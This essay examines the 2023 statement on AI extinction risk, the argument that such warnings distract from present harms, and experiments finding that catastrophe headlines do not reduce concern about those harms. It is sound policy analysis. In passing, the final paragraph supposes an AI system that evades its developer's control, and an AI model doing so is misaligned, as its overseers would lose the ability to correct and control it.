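In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry leaders, including the heads of the leading laboratories, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability, deadline or policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign.

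Critics say such warnings distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and lost jobs. TVW reports a related worry that fear of doomsday could lead to rules that favour large technology companies over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI will determine what information people see.

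Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They publicly registered their plans, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried the participants were about different dangers.

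In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which suggests that concern is not a fixed quantity. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

These results are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people stop caring about discrimination once they have read about extinction. The experiments didn't test how limited resources, such as hearing time, newspaper space and charitable funds, are divided between the two subjects. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has only four left after it spends six on superintelligence, even if every member cares about both subjects. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effects of years of coverage.

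Supporters of the warnings can answer that much of the work overlaps. A rule that makes companies report incidents can reveal both a system that discriminates and one that evades its developer's control. But research on how to control a superintelligence does little for someone refused a loan by a biased program. To find out whether work on existential risk has displaced work on present harms, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and enforcement before and after the warnings became prominent, which is harder than testing how people respond to headlines.
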